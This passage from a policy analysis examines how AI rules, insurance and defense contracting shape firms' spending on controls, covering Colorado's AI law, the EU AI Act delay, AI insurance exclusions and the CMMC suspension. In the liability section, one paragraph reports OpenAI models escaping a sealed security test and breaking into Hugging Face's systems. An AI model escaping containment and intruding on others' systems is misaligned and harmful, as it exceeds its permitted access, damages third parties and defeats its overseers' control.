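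Companies are also waiting to learn how widely the law will apply. Under the October draft rules, the state would presume that a system had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched it. If the Denver recruiter looks at the ranking and then calls the top applicant, the company would have to show that she chose independently. Crenshaw objects that this confuses agreement with influence. He has a point, but without such a presumption, employers could easily exempt themselves, as they can in New York.

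The Chamber of Commerce wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. Technology and banking groups also complained about the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage and challenge state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department and directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

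The executive order couldn't repeal state laws, so its main immediate effect was to make companies less sure which ones would last. The Commerce Department had missed its deadline and still hadn't published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared that spring.

The Justice Department's move against Colorado seems to have been its first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). The announcement didn't mention the task force, so the order may not have directly caused the move.

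Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes Colorado's rewrite to federal scrutiny and Governor Polis's doubts. Polis had those doubts in 2024, long before the order, and he released a proposed replacement in March 2026, before xAI sued. Federal pressure probably hastened a rewrite that was already likely. It may also have shaped the content, since the Justice Department had attacked the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the new law drops it.

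The order hasn't stopped other states from regulating AI. Mills reports that a Connecticut AI law that began to apply in October 2026 requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part.

### What companies spent

The most direct evidence on spending comes from the AI Pact survey, which asked about a duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies have had to ensure that their staff have a "sufficient level of AI literacy", a standard the Act leaves vague. In the survey, 54% of respondents said this uncertainty had led them to spend extra, even though they were already training their staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and about 17% at up to €50,000.

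Some companies paid extra for training to meet the EU's AI literacy duty, which looks like the caution that Calfee and Craswell's model predicts for a moderately vague rule. The European Commission proposed dropping the duty nine months after it began to apply, and the European Parliament's committees wanted to soften it. The training may still have been useful.

The survey is small, and the 54% is 20 of 37 companies. The companies had volunteered to comply early, so they were probably more willing to spend than most. They also answered while the Commission was deciding which rules to cut, which gave them a reason to report high costs.

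In the same survey, a fifth of respondents expected their compliance costs to be at least 80% higher without standards, and about 27% expected them to be 20% to 50% higher. Those shares could represent as few as three and four companies out of 15. The answers are also forecasts, since the high-risk rules hadn't taken effect.

Official estimates don't help much. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would cost a company that follows standard business procedures at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. If €10,000 is right, an 80% increase would add only €8,000, which is a poor reason to make job applicants wait another 16 months for protection. But the estimate could be far too low, as the SEC's was for Sarbanes-Oxley. The Commission now acknowledges that it has no reliable calculations of the Act's cost to businesses.

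The Commission estimated that changing the high-risk timeline would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing, although Parliament and the Council later chose a different one. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package simplistic and one-sided.

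The evidence from Colorado is mostly anecdote and lobbying. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) says businesses getting ready for the old law were "preparing for the wrong thing", but a lawyer's comment can't establish how many had spent any money. Crenshaw fairly complains that the state has published no cost analysis, but the Chamber's own argument that companies need more time also lacks figures.

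Demand for auditors could be a useful indicator, because a company that books an outside assessment is probably serious about complying. The Commission's staff paper warns that delays in approving assessors could hold up products or force companies to hire assessors in other countries. That prediction is about the supply of assessors, so it doesn't show whether companies canceled assessments after the postponement. The other evidence here doesn't show whether they cut their budgets.

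### Whether delay rewards waiting

The case for delay is that early spending can be wasted. Suppose the Lyon company would pay €200,000 to prepare without standards and another €80,000 to redo part of the work once they arrive. If it waited for the standards, it would pay €120,000, saving €160,000. The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. If preparing early would have prevented more than €10,000 of harm to applicants in each of those months, it would have been better for society than waiting.

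Consumer groups, other campaigners and some standards bodies warned the Commission that delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. The warning was a prediction, and those making it had an interest in keeping the original dates. But a company does have more to gain by waiting if it expects the next deadline to move too.

Suppose the Lyon company would lose €240,000 more by waiting than by preparing if the date holds, because it would have to stop selling the tool for a while. If the date slips, preparing early would cost it €160,000 more than waiting. It should prepare if it thinks the date has more than a 40% chance of holding. A company that gave the original deadline a 60% chance of holding would have prepared for it. If the postponement led it to give future deadlines only a 30% chance, it would wait next time.

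Waiting can also make another postponement more likely. Lawmakers will find it harder to enforce a deadline that most companies are about to miss, and companies that expect this have less reason to get ready.

Both arguments are right about some controls. The Commission's proposal did not change the substance of Europe's high-risk requirements, so early work on data quality, security and record-keeping should keep most of its value. The standards are more likely to change how a company documents and tests its system, so postponing some of that work makes sense. Lawmakers could have started the basic duties on time and delayed only those that depended heavily on the standards. Colorado dropped entire duties, so companies that had waited there saved more and have more reason to wait again.

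Europe's delay will also have a lasting effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The Lyon company could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless its customers insisted on them. It would then have a reason to avoid any major redesign, even one that made the tool fairer.

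## Insurers' requirements for cyber and AI cover

While governments postpone their AI rules, insurers can set requirements for companies that want cover against hacking or lawsuits. An insurer loses money if it accepts too many careless customers. Cyber insurers became much stricter about controls after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Insurance for AI is less developed, and American insurers have so far put more effort into excluding AI from their policies than into getting customers to use it safely.

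### How an insurer can stand in for a rule

An insurer can use the application form to ask about a company's controls and turn the company down if it lacks them. The insurer can also charge safer customers less, make a control a condition of cover, or exclude a type of loss. After a loss, it can refuse to pay if the company's answers were false.

Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

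In the earlier example, the Denver staffing company expected to lose $4 million from lawsuits, lost clients and leaks, and spent $1 million on controls that halved the expected loss. Suppose it now insures 80% of these losses for a premium that doesn't depend on its controls. It bears only $0.8 million of the expected loss, so even the first dollar spent on controls saves it less than a dollar, and it buys none. The expected harm to applicants doubles, from $2.5 million to $5 million. If the insurer instead lowers the premium by as much as the controls reduce expected claims, the company gets the full benefit of its controls and spends $1 million again. The insurer could achieve the same result by making those controls a condition of cover.

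Even a well-designed policy won't get the company to spend $2 million, the amount that is best for everyone combined. The insurer pays only what the company would otherwise have to pay, so if no law makes the company compensate the applicants it harms, the insurer has no reason to protect them either. Insurers can therefore make up for a missing rule about controls, but not for a missing rule about who pays for the harm. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a California policy report, similarly warns that insurance probably won't work without liability.

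### What cyber insurers began to require

Early cyber policies mostly covered leaks of personal data. State laws required companies to report those leaks, so insurers had some idea of how often they happened. Insurers knew much less about ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a huge, unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

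Insurers also became choosier about their customers. They commonly asked for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone code, besides a password. They asked for backups that an attacker on the main network couldn't reach, so a company could restore its files without paying a ransom. Many also wanted endpoint monitoring, software that checks individual computers for signs of an intruder.

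Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor login standard. They probably did help, but regulators and software companies were promoting it too, so its spread is a poor measure of what insurers achieved. Comparing companies whose insurers required it with similar companies whose insurers didn't would be more informative.

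The evidence from claims is also hard to interpret. Cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, jumped in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to about its earlier level. Higher prices alone can produce such a fall. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million, doubling its premiums cuts the ratio from 70% to 35% even if claims stay the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that premiums later came down too, which suggests that claims did fall. But it attributes the surge to the pandemic, when attackers exploited the sudden move to remote work, so claims might have fallen without the new controls.

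Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its controls, and they based most premiums on revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often saved nothing. Insurers could have inspected their customers more closely, but brokers and clients preferred a quick form, and a strict insurer risked losing business to a less demanding one.

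Insurers also lacked good evidence about which controls worked, and were partly to blame. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the findings came up in a lawsuit. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS, adds another of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticisms, that insurers may have helped finance ransomware by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

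These criticisms weaken the claim that insurers reward good security with lower prices more than they weaken the claim that insurers can enforce a minimum. An insurer that can't tell good security from excellent security can still refuse to cover a company without multi-factor authentication. If insurers check the answers they receive, companies would have reason to adopt the controls listed on the application form, but little reason to do more.

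### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), a 150-employee electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Travelers specifically asked about multi-factor login, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. ICS's chief executive signed the application (Carrier Management, 2022), and Travelers issued the policy in April 2022.

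The policy was for $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Ransomware attackers struck ICS in May, apparently the second such attack on the company in two years. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor login only for its firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving the network. ICS's server and other systems did not have this protection, according to Browne Jacobson, another law firm.

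On July 6 Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). ICS gave in, and on August 26 the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception", with no cover for anyone's past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022).

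The companies settled, so the court never ruled on whether ICS had answered falsely or how much of its network the question covered. An executive with little technical knowledge might honestly have thought that protecting the firewall justified a "yes".

The threat of losing cover over a false answer to an insurer may be too weak to make a company buy a security control. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would use up its $1 million of cover, and extending multi-factor login to every system would cost $40,000 a year. If the insurer investigates half of all large claims, falsely saying that every system has multi-factor login costs the company an expected $25,000 a year in lost cover, which is less than the price of the control. If the insurer investigates every large claim, the expected loss rises to $50,000 a year, and buying the control is less expensive. Disputes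 in which insurers contest cover because of a false answer probably make companies expect more investigations.

Travelers discovered the gap in ICS's multi-factor login only after the attack. If Travelers had inspected the network in April, ICS might have extended multi-factor login in time, though a thorough inspection is expensive for a $1 million policy. Rescission can also hurt people who had no part in the application. If customers had sued ICS over the attack, for example, they would have received nothing from the rescinded policy.

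ICS's answer was a self-attestation, like the ones many government contractors make about their security. Most of the questions insurers now ask about AI also rely on companies' self-reporting.

### Taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies written before the boom in generative AI didn't mention it, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Fenwick, a law firm, compares it to the "silent cyber" cover that insurers once provided by accident, then excluded, and later sold separately. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favor, so an insurer that doesn't want to pay for AI losses has good reason to exclude them explicitly.

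Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which cover a business that injures people or damages property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes narrower versions that remove cover only for personal and advertising injury or only for claims about a company's products and finished work.

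Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone accused it of using AI.

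Insurers are quickly filing for AI exclusions. Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and Berkley had all filed by April to use Verisk's exclusion wording or their own, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that states had approved over 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states.

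A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but the insurer might never use it. AIG said it had no current plans to. In July a Verisk vice president who had helped write the exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The 2,369 records also can't show how many companies have lost cover, because they aren't a count of customers' policies.

CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. The exclusions include combinations that nobody would expect a policy to cover, such as a patent dispute under a cyber policy, so the gap in cover is smaller than the count suggests. For the staffing company, the important entry is discrimination claims over AI hiring tools, which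 employment practices policies still covered.

An exclusion gives companies no guidance on which controls to buy, and it removes cover from those that test their AI thoroughly as well as those that don't. It may still make companies more careful. In the Denver example, the company spent nothing on controls when it had insurance at a flat price and $1 million when it was uninsured. But companies respond this way only if they know about the exclusion, and Erin Kenneally says in an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most don't know they have lost AI cover. Her company sells evidence to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. If she is right, though, these companies are behaving as though they were insured when they would bear the whole of any AI loss themselves.

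While some insurers are retreating from AI cover, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing it explicitly into their main business policies.

### Policies that cover AI failures

A few specialists sell insurance designed for AI. CSIS describes the main products.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Highest limit reported |
|---|---|---|
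| Munich Re | An AI model that performs worse than an agreed target | Not given |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI risks of companies such as the voice developer ElevenLabs | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI at midsize and large companies | Not given |
| AXA XL | Tampered training data, misuse of others' content and violations of the EU's AI Act | Not given |

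Munich Re has sold its AI insurance since 2018 and has the clearest test. For example, it might evaluate a mortgage-screening tool, agree with the customer on a target of 95% accuracy, and pay if accuracy falls to 90%. Someone therefore has to measure the tool's performance both before and after the cover starts, which is more than most companies' internal AI rules require. The insurance encourages fairness only if the target includes it, because a tool can be 95% accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group of borrowers.

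The insurer Beazley relies more on structured questions about how a company governs its AI, and makes cover conditional on the answers. In response, companies might assign responsibility for their AI systems, or they might only write the policy document that Beazley asks about. CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

The AXA XL policy is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It excludes companies that use a service such as ChatGPT, which are probably the largest group of potential customers. An insurer can examine how a developer trained its model, but a company that uses another firm's model often can't say how it was trained.

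These policies are still rare, and Kenneally says most companies haven't bought one. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) reported that no "admitted" product (one sold through the ordinary state-regulated market) replaced the cover that the new exclusions remove. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed AI cover and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Like the managers in the 2019 experiment, the buyers committed no money by answering.

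### When insurance makes companies safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers are likely to reduce harm when they have enough information to estimate the risk, a large stake in preventing the loss and some way to monitor their customers. Companies also need a reason to buy cover. The paper's author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from more AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

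Insurers have little data on ordinary AI users or frontier developers, but they can fill the gap more easily for ordinary users by selling them small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting prices. The early claims will vary enormously. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot's false answer, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. In between, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used a fake video of its executives. Cyber records may not help much, since Hinton's article reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

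Insurers have to model how a catastrophic accident might happen, as they do for nuclear plants and terrorist attacks, because it isn't sensible to wait for claims to learn about the risk. The paper finds that they have done fairly well at pricing dangers they had thought of but missed others, such as the effect of long lockdowns on businesses. Frontier AI models are difficult even to test. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers can't evaluate the most capable models because developers restrict access to them.

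Insurers put more effort into a policy when they stand to lose more on it. Insurance insiders told one researcher that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. A company like ICS gets a standard form. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. The insurance seems to have reduced serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but had weak or even harmful effects on frequent minor pollution.

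Small AI policies can also add up to an enormous loss, because thousands of companies use the same few models. A defect in one model could lead to 10,000 claims, and the insurer can't fix the model. It can only ask its customers to test the output or switch to another developer.

A policy for a frontier developer would be large enough to get an insurer's attention, but much smaller than the worst possible loss. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. The paper estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and that insurers would probably not offer a frontier developer much more than $500 million against catastrophes. It estimates that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million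 a year.

An insurer whose policy has a $300 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of harm. It therefore has good reason to demand controls that make a large accident less likely, but no reason to pay for controls that only reduce the damage from $50 billion to $1 billion. Standard policies also exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the worst disasters people fear from AI.

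Monitoring by insurers works well in some industries. American nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. In one study the paper cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. An insurer could similarly ask the staffing company for regular test results and a sample of its rankings. But many insurers don't know whether a customer uses AI, according to a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association.

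Frontier developers are harder to monitor because the important information is technical and secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors get access to developers' models, records and staff, and report conclusions that insurers and others can rely on. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still depend heavily on what the developer tells them.

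Ordinary companies often have strong reasons to buy cover, because business customers may refuse to work with an uninsured supplier and one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm. They also can't pass much of the risk back to the AI developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. If a staffing company pays OpenAI $60,000 a year for its model and loses a $2 million discrimination case, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI.

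The largest developers can pay big claims themselves, as Anthropic agreed to do with its copyright settlement. A developer can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered. A captive can organize a company's savings for future losses, but it doesn't add an independent insurer that can demand better controls.

For these reasons the paper recommends a narrow legal requirement that a few frontier developers buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, without using captives. The aim is for them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. A mutual could borrow the developers' engineers and would share in the savings from safety research. But developers might go easy on one another, so a mutual would need enough independence to refuse one of its owners.

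Ordinary AI users come closer to meeting the conditions, at least for frequent, measurable failures. Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic and expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers. They would rather governments required companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data. Their doubts seem most justified for frontier developers, who have little need to buy cover and whose risks are hardest for outsiders to assess.

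### How unclear liability law affects insurance

Insurers have to predict what courts will make their customers pay. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and CSIS reports that AI companies' contracts now largely determine who bears the cost in both Europe and the United States. This uncertainty about liability both reduces demand for insurance and raises its price.

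Suppose courts haven't decided whether employers are responsible for bias in the AI models they rent. A staffing company that rents one thinks there is a 25% chance that courts will hold employers responsible. In that case, it would have a 4% chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $400,000 a year. Otherwise it would owe nothing. The company therefore values a year of cover against such lawsuits at about $100,000.

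An unfavorable ruling would expose all of the insurer's customers at once, so the insurer can't spread that risk across them as it can the risk of a single lawsuit. It might therefore ask for a premium of $300,000. The company declines, and no insurer examines its controls. If courts had clearly held employers responsible, the company might have paid $450,000 for cover against a loss that could ruin it, and the insurer could have required testing as a condition.

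Insurers also have almost no court decisions to help them price accidents in which AI systems harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the damage. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

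The kind of liability also affects how much an insurer gains from preventing harm. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer can then reduce its claims by helping customers look careful, for example by hiring lawyers to keep damaging findings private. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the insurer has more to gain from preventing that harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors clear and strict rules partly for this reason.

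Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive overall. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If companies must insure the same injuries again, they will pass the cost on through higher prices. The public would then be worse off unless strict liability prevented enough harm to justify paying for two sets of insurance.

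## Security and AI conditions in government contracts

A government can refuse to buy from a company with weak controls, just as an insurer can refuse to cover it. The US Department of Defense has used this power since 2017, when it began requiring contractors that hold sensitive military information to meet a detailed security standard. For years it mostly let contractors assess their own compliance. In July 2026, four months before the main deadline, it suspended a plan to have outsiders check their compliance. Agencies that buy AI now set conditions too, but most are much less precise than the department's standard.

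### A clear standard that contractors checked themselves

NIST SP 800-171 is a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Its 110 requirements include limiting who can open files, keeping logs and using multi-factor login. They apply to contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but can't be made public, such as the drawings for an aircraft part.

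Contractors were much surer of what this standard required than European firms were of what "appropriate" security meant. Their main doubt was whether anyone would check their compliance. The department relied on contractors' own statements and verified only some of them, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

From 2020, contractors also had to report a score. The score starts at 110 and drops by up to five points for each requirement the contractor hasn't met, so it can fall well below zero. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives these scores a confidence level of "Low" because contractors score themselves.

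That caution was justified. In 2022, when the rule was five years old, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Those ten can't represent the whole industry, and a contractor can be in violation while meeting most of the 110 requirements.

Contractors admit to large gaps. MeriTalk reports that in a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, perhaps because they were preparing for outside assessments and checked their own answers more carefully.

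The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, had a similar experience when it had to meet the standard. The Cyber AB (2026) admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It points out that security staff who report a flaw to their bosses may seem to be confessing to bad work, so a company can report an inaccurate score without intending to deceive.

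### When a false score becomes a false claim

If a contractor lies, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties. An employee who reports the lie can receive a share of the money. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, settled a separate cybersecurity case for $8.4 million in May 2025.

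Cybersecurity settlements under the Act totaled $52 million in the last fiscal year, according to Pacific CMMC Intelligence, a compliance newsletter. The defense supply chain includes more than 100,000 companies. If one in ten had misreported its score, the settlements would average about $5,200 for each of those companies, even including settlements from outside defense. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*, a security vendor's review of its own forecasts, reports talk of more than 100 pending cases but no settlements so far in 2026.

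Weak enforcement also affects which companies win contracts. Suppose two machine shops bid to make aircraft parts for $1 million a year, and meeting the standard costs $100,000 a year. A shop that falsely claims to meet it can bid up to $100,000 less than an honest one. If getting caught would cost $3 million, lying is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 3.3% a year. Self-attestation can therefore cause compliant suppliers to lose contracts.

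### Outside assessment and its suspension

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) in 2019, simplified it after complaints and finalized the new version in 2024. The program made most contractors prove that they met existing security requirements before they could win a contract, but didn't add new security requirements for them.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add | Status |
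|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment as a condition of new contracts | In force |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment for many contractors with controlled information | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment for the most sensitive programs | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC conditions in all covered contracts | Suspended |

An outside assessor reads the contractor's policies and records, interviews its employees and tests selected controls. This is a much stronger check than a questionnaire, but it has weaknesses. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, just as companies choose and pay their auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes gaps that government auditors found in how assessors got their authorization.

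Officials suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026, citing the burden on small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than 100,000 companies needed assessments and about 100 assessors were approved to do them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Those assessors are organizations, and the Cyber AB counts over 1,100 certified individuals.

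Vendors dispute the shortage of assessors. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* says assessors had capacity for 1,496 assessments in one month and used 8% of it because contractors weren't ready. ISI sells help preparing for assessments, so it has an interest in that explanation. Both sides could be right, with assessors having spare capacity now but too little at a deadline, since 1,496 assessments a month would take five and a half years to cover 100,000 companies.

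DefenseScoop reports that some contractors had put off preparing, partly because the program took years to start. Their waiting left assessors with little work and no reason to hire. The resulting shortage helped officials justify a postponement, which rewarded the contractors that had waited. The GAO had warned in March that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors.

About 2,000 contractors had already earned certificates. Davies assured them that their money was not "spent in vain". That is true of what they spent on better security, but the assessment itself is worth less if competitors no longer need one. The Cyber AB has asked the department to keep the certificates valid under any new program.

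The suspension gives some evidence on whether companies cut spending when a deadline moves. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to an annual survey by Redspin had a certificate or were still working toward one, and that security spending was largely unchanged. Redspin sells assessments, and its respondents may be unusually committed. Companies had probably also set their 2026 budgets before July. But the result is plausible because the suspension left the 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the False Claims Act in place. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns contractors not to mistake the suspension for a reprieve.

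By late October, the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Officials had earlier declined to rule out canceling the program.

### Two very different cost estimates

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost at $593,800. Most of the gap is probably the cost of the security controls themselves, which the Pentagon left out because contractors should have had them since 2017.

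The SBA also estimated a cost of $388,600 for firms that could assess themselves, about $205,000 less than its other figure, according to PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*. By these estimates, a company that follows the rules still pays about 65% of what it would have paid without the suspension. If the suspension saves a company much more than $205,000, it probably wasn't going to meet the standard anyway.

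Even the smaller estimate could drive some firms out of defense work. A certificate lasts three years, so $102,000 comes to $34,000 a year. If the Ohio shop makes an 8% profit on defense work, the assessment uses up its profit on the first $425,000 of yearly defense sales. A shop that sells less than that to the military would do better to stick to tractor parts. It may be able to raise its prices, but not if it competes with bigger shops that spread the same cost over more work.

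It is unclear how many firms have left defense work. The SBA (2026) says costs caused many to "leave or consider leaving", but it does not separate the two groups. The Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone found three aerospace companies that each had a handful of suppliers unwilling to comply. When a supplier with poor security leaves, the drawings it would have held are safer, but the Pentagon has fewer places to buy parts.

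### Paperwork under a specific standard

A detailed standard can still produce token compliance. The Cyber AB said the controls that reduced its risk most were multi-factor login, strict limits on access, monitoring and prompt software updates, while documentation created the most work for the least security. It wrote its risk assessments to match the words assessors looked for, and produced too many documents because it was unclear how much detail was enough. The Cyber AB depends on the program for its existence, so its praise for outside assessment deserves some skepticism, but these complaints are more credible because they reflect badly on a process it helps run.

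Some of the overspending comes from unclear scope. Companies that hold only basic contract information need to meet 15 requirements, not 110. But *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) describes feedback that the department marks its controlled information inconsistently. CSIS reports that large contractors therefore impose the 110 requirements on suppliers that don't currently need controlled information, in case they share some later. A shop that makes ordinary bolts may have to build a secure network for drawings it never receives. The shop pays for the large contractor's legal protection, at least until it can raise its prices.

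Better labels would fix much of this without weakening any control. The department could also let companies prove some controls with a technical test instead of a written policy. For example, an assessor could check two-factor authentication by trying to log in without the second factor.

### Britain's five controls

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, has a much shorter list of requirements. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malicious software. Central government requires a certificate for some contracts, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a hands-on technical test.

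The basic certificate costs the smallest companies a little over £300 plus tax, though fixing old computers may cost far more. Despite the low price, only about 3% of businesses said they had it in the government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches. Purchasing rules evidently apply to few British companies, and most of the others don't get certified voluntarily.

The controls themselves seem to work. Researchers at Lancaster University tested them against 200 common vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet, and found that they fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. Because the researchers decided where to apply the controls, the result isn't skewed by careful companies being more likely to get certified. But they tested properly set up controls, and a questionnaire can't guarantee that a company has set its controls up properly.

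The government often cites a statistic that organizations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but this is weaker evidence. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 12% chance, and all of the careful companies but none of the careless ones get certified. Certified companies would then make 92% fewer claims even if certification had no effect.

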